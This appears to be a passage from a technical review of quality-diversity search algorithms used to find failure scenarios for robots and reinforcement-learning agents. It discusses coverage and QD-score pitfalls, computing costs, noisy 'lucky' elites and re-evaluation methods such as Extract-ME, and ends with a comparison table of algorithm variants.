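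Some archive cells are impossible to fill. On the planar arm, CMA-MEGA filled 74% of all cells, which was about 95% of the reachable ones. For a robot simulator, the reachable share is usually unknown. Coverage can still be compared between algorithms run on the same archive, because they face the same limit, but 60% coverage in one study may be a better result than 80% in another.

Coverage also depends on the range chosen for each measure. In the joystick archive, human variation ranges from 0 to 11.2 centimetres, divided into 100 intervals. Reaching the top interval requires all five disturbances to be within about 2 millimetres of their 5-centimetre limit. Ending the range at 10 centimetres would remove these nearly unreachable cells and raise coverage without improving the search.

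A narrow range can also hide differences between scenarios. Bhatt and colleagues' archive for workspace I covers wrong-goal probabilities from 0.35 to 1, yet one scenario they replayed from it had a probability of 0.3. The archive evidently puts scenarios outside its range into an edge cell, where they compete with each other even if their measures differ.

QD-scores also depend on the scale of the objective. When Bhatt and colleagues changed how the joystick robot assists, they also raised the time limit from 10 to 20 seconds. DSAS's score rose from 21,400 to 41,250, but fell from 86% to 83% of the maximum possible score.

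The same task can give different scores in two papers. Random search on the joystick task scored 7,782 in the 2021 study and 9,647 in the 2023 study, with the same number of cells and evaluations. The standard error in 2023 was only 25, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and something in the set-up probably changed. SAS scores 2.7 times as much as random search when compared with the 2021 baseline, but 2.2 times as much when compared with the 2023 baseline from its own study.

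Coverage also doesn't measure how many cells hold failures. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* counted those cells separately for three trained agents: a spacecraft that has to land, a two-legged walker and a taxi on a grid. Each method ran 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds. MAP-Elites found 206%, 30% and 12% more failing scenarios than random testing on the three tasks, respectively. These failures filled significantly more cells than those from random testing only on the spacecraft task, where they filled 189% more.

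By another metric, the spacecraft failures were less varied than those from random testing, with final states up to 30% closer together. The archive's measures were the craft's position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. According to the paper, the craft probably touched down in many places but then hit the same edge of the terrain.

The choice of measures also affected how many failures the search found. Across four pairs of measures on the walker, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing. Novelty Search, which selects for new behaviour without using the objective, ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more.

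### What each unit of cost leaves out

Iteration counts don't show how many scenarios a search tested, because the number tested per iteration varies. Ten thousand iterations meant 370,000 evaluations for CMA-MEGA in 2021 and 5.4 million for CMA-MAE in 2022.

The number of evaluations doesn't show how many times each scenario was run. An Overcooked search with 10,000 evaluations took 500,000 runs because it simulated each kitchen 50 times. The count also omits the computing needed for gradients, repair and surrogate models.

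A count of rollouts includes repeated runs but doesn't reflect how long each run lasts. A joystick run lasts at most 10 simulated seconds and a three-box run up to 100. Published counts also usually leave out preparation, such as training a generative model. Bhatt and colleagues tuned the step sizes of CMA-MAE and MAP-Elites for the three-box task, and the 10,000 evaluations don't include the simulations used for this tuning.

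Wall-clock time includes everything that happens during the search, but it depends on the hardware. Bhatt and colleagues' runs each took 2 to 10 hours on the joystick task and 12 to 24 hours on the three-box task. Each run had 16 CPU cores on their cluster, plus a GPU if it used a surrogate.

Machine-hours of simulation are a more useful unit for planning. If one run takes two minutes, 10,000 evaluations take 333 machine-hours. With 16 cores running one simulation each, that is about 21 hours, which fits the reported times. If the outcome is random and each scenario needs four rollouts, the total rises to 1,333 machine-hours, or 56 days on one machine.

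A hundred machines would finish in about 13 hours, provided the search can propose enough scenarios at once, as MAP-Elites can and BOP-Elites can't.

The computing time helps explain why so few studies compare algorithms on failures. At two minutes per simulation, the 80 runs for the two main three-box settings required about 26,700 machine-hours, or three years on one machine. SAS and DSAS ran only five times each, instead of ten, because of limits on the use of graphics processors.

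### How an archive collects lucky results

When the outcome of a scenario is random, an archive tends to keep exaggerated scores. Suppose a scenario has a true failure rate of 0.5. The chance that it fails in all four rollouts is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. If the search tries ten such scenarios in the same cell, the chance that at least one fails every time is

1 − (15/16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

After a hundred such scenarios, the chance is above 99%. The archive then lists a scenario as always causing failure when the agent actually succeeds in it half the time. No later scenario can score higher, so the false result stays and keeps out a scenario in which the agent does fail every time.

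The final archive holds the highest score recorded in each cell, so more evaluations raise the QD-score even if the search finds no worse failures. This can distort comparisons between algorithms, because one that tests many scenarios in the same cells has more chances of a lucky score in each. Gradual acceptance thresholds slow this effect during the search but don't remove it from the final archive.

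Noise in the measures puts scenarios in the wrong cells. If the measure is how long a person and a robot wait for each other, one unusual run can place an ordinary scenario in a cell for long waits, and that cell then counts as filled. Measures computed directly from the scenario parameters, such as the distance between two bottles, don't have this problem.

### Corrected scores and Extract-QD

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls an archive with such misplaced solutions an illusory archive. To correct it, the tester evaluates every elite many more times, places each one in an empty archive according to its average measures, and keeps only the elite with the best average objective in each cell. The QD-score of this new archive is the corrected QD-score.

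Suppose an archive has three elites with recorded failure rates of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, for a QD-score of 2.5. New runs show that the first and third each fail half the time, while the second still fails at a rate of 0.75. They also show that the third belongs in the second's cell, so it is dropped because its failure rate is lower. The corrected archive has two filled cells instead of three and a QD-score of 1.25.

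Correcting the archive after the search can't bring back good solutions that were displaced by ones that scored well by luck. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) therefore re-evaluates elites during the search. Its algorithm, Extract-ME, changes MAP-Elites as follows, here with 128 evaluations per generation.

1. Mutate randomly chosen elites to create 96 new solutions.
2. Remove 32 stored solutions from the archive, favouring those that rank highest in their cells.
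3. Evaluate all 128 solutions and add the results to each one's record.
4. Sort them back into the archive according to their updated estimates.

Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so if the top candidate's high score turns out to be luck, the next one takes its place. A re-evaluated candidate can also move to another cell.

Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, proposed giving every algorithm the same number of evaluations per generation to make comparisons fair. Flageat and colleagues later used 1,024. With that number, ordinary MAP-Elites can test 1,024 new solutions per generation, while a version that tests each solution 32 times can try only 32. They ran each algorithm ten times on a planar arm, with noise in either the objective or the measures, and on three simulated walking robots. They estimated the true values from the median of 512 new evaluations.

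Extract-ME matched the best other method on every task except the four-legged robot, where it beat them all. Ordinary MAP-Elites was among the worst on every task. Testing every solution 32 times worked well when the measures were noisy but left too few evaluations for exploration on the harder tasks. Re-evaluating the whole archive in each generation would have exceeded the budget on two tasks.

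A second experiment added the same changes to PGA-MAP-Elites. The corrected QD-score rose on all three walking tasks, even though a quarter of the evaluations no longer went to new solutions. None of these tasks involved searching for failures, but lucky elites arise in the same way in failure search.

The full correction takes too long on a slow simulator. At two minutes per run, 512 evaluations take 17 hours for a single scenario. A tester could instead run the 50 worst failures 20 more times each, which takes 33 machine-hours, or 2.5% of the 1,333-hour search. A scenario with a true failure rate of 0.5 has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing at least 18 of those 20 runs. The reported failure rate should come from the new runs alone, because the tester selected the scenarios for their failures in the original runs.

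### Whether a cleverer search pays

Two recent studies tested more selective ways of searching. Calamita and colleagues tried their biased parent selection on a four-legged robot that walks in any direction.

A moderate bias towards parents with high objectives gave a QD-score of 4.04 million, against 4.02 million for uniform selection. Under this bias, the top-ranked parent was about seven times as likely to be chosen as the bottom-ranked one. A strong bias, with a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, reduced the QD-score by 44% in an archive of 1,024 solutions and by 64% in one of 4,096. In the larger archive, coverage fell from almost 100% to 52%, while the best objective hardly changed. The moderate result is more informative, because such extreme bias was always likely to reduce variety.

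Parents with short lineages more often had offspring that entered the archive, but those with long lineages more often had offspring that were still there 1,000 generations later. Favouring parents with long lineages gave a QD-score of 3.130 million and favouring those with short lineages gave 3.125 million, compared with 3.156 million for uniform selection. These differences were within the variation between runs.

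*The Pursuit of Diversity* presents INDAGO-NEXUS, a search method that rewards both predicted failure and variety, whereas the earlier INDAGO rewards only predicted failure. To count distinct failures, the researchers ran the tests and grouped the failed runs by how the agent moved.

Over 50 runs on a parking agent, INDAGO-NEXUS found a median of 10 failures, fewer than INDAGO's 14.5, but they were of 7 distinct kinds, compared with 5 for INDAGO. On a self-driving car, INDAGO-NEXUS found 5.5 kinds and INDAGO found 3. On a simulated humanoid, both methods found one kind, and INDAGO-NEXUS found one failure in total while INDAGO found two.

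The gain depended on how the method chose which configurations to keep. The versions that found 7 kinds of parking failure kept the configuration with the best compromise between predicted failure and difference. Versions that kept the one most likely to fail found only 3 or 4 kinds, fewer than INDAGO, so the second objective helped only when the final selection took it into account.

The paper also reports that the time to the first failure fell by up to 67%, but INDAGO's times barely varied between runs. On the car, the median was 3,252, with an interquartile range of only 0.35. This suggests that the times measure a fixed running time rather than the time to the first failure, so the improvement in speed is uncertain.

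### The variants side by side

The budgets in this table come from published experiments and are not minimum requirements. The coverage column lists the kind of task because most of the results do not come from searches for failures.

| Variant | What it needs | Number of parameters | Evaluation cost | Best evidence on coverage | Effect on realism | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
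| MAP-Elites | Simulation results only | 9 in the joystick task; spreads slowly with 100 | 10,000 evaluations | Joystick failures: 63% of cells, against 48% for random search | None | Most mutations stop improving the archive |
| CMA-ME | Finely graded, stable scores | Up to about 100 | 10,000 to 5.4 million evaluations | Card-game policies: 29%, against 21% for MAP-Elites | None | Restarts before it has adapted; leaves severe failures too early |
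| CMA-MAE | Scores above the starting threshold and repeated hits per cell | 6 to 64 in failure search; about 20,000 with a cheaper covariance | 800 to 5.4 million evaluations | Test function: 83%, against 60% for line mutation; joystick failures: QD-score 53% above MAP-Elites | None | Thresholds barely move if cells get few hits; does badly with ten measures |
| CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA | Gradients of the objective and measures | 1,000 to 9,216 | 370,000 evaluations plus gradients | Test function: 100%, against 14% for line mutation | None | Flat scores and sudden jumps give useless gradients |
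| Estimated gradients | Many extra simulations; rewards at each time step for policy gradients | About 20,000 controller weights | A million episodes or more | Humanoid controllers: 99%, against 32% without measure gradients | None | Turns noise in tied scores into full-length steps |
| Latent space search | A generative model and training examples | 32 for game levels; 16,384 for an image model | 10,000 evaluations plus training | Mario scenes: 21.5% with CMA-ME, against 11% for random search | Keeps scenes similar to the training examples | Misses failures that the model can't generate |
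| Repair | Rules in the form of linear constraints | 6 coordinates for three boxes; 6,858 solver variables for a game level | No simulations, but 0.13 seconds to over four hours per layout | No separate figure | Enforces the stated rules | Turns many proposals into the same scenario |
| Gaussian-process surrogates | Smooth scores with little noise | About 10 | About 1,000 evaluations | Wing profiles: QD-score 7% above MAP-Elites with 40 times the evaluations | None | Predicts badly near jumps and with many parameters |
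| Neural surrogates | A slow simulator and enough runs for training | 6 to 9 in robot tasks; 256 tiles in mazes | 10,000 to 100,000 evaluations plus training | Robot failures: QD-score up to 29% above CMA-MAE | None, though model errors can attract the search to extreme scenarios | Never simulates failures that the model rates as mild |
| Re-evaluation with Extract-ME | Repeated runs of stored solutions | 8 to about 300 | A quarter of the evaluations | Arm and walking tasks: corrected QD-score at least equal to the best alternative | None | Leaves fewer evaluations for new scenarios |
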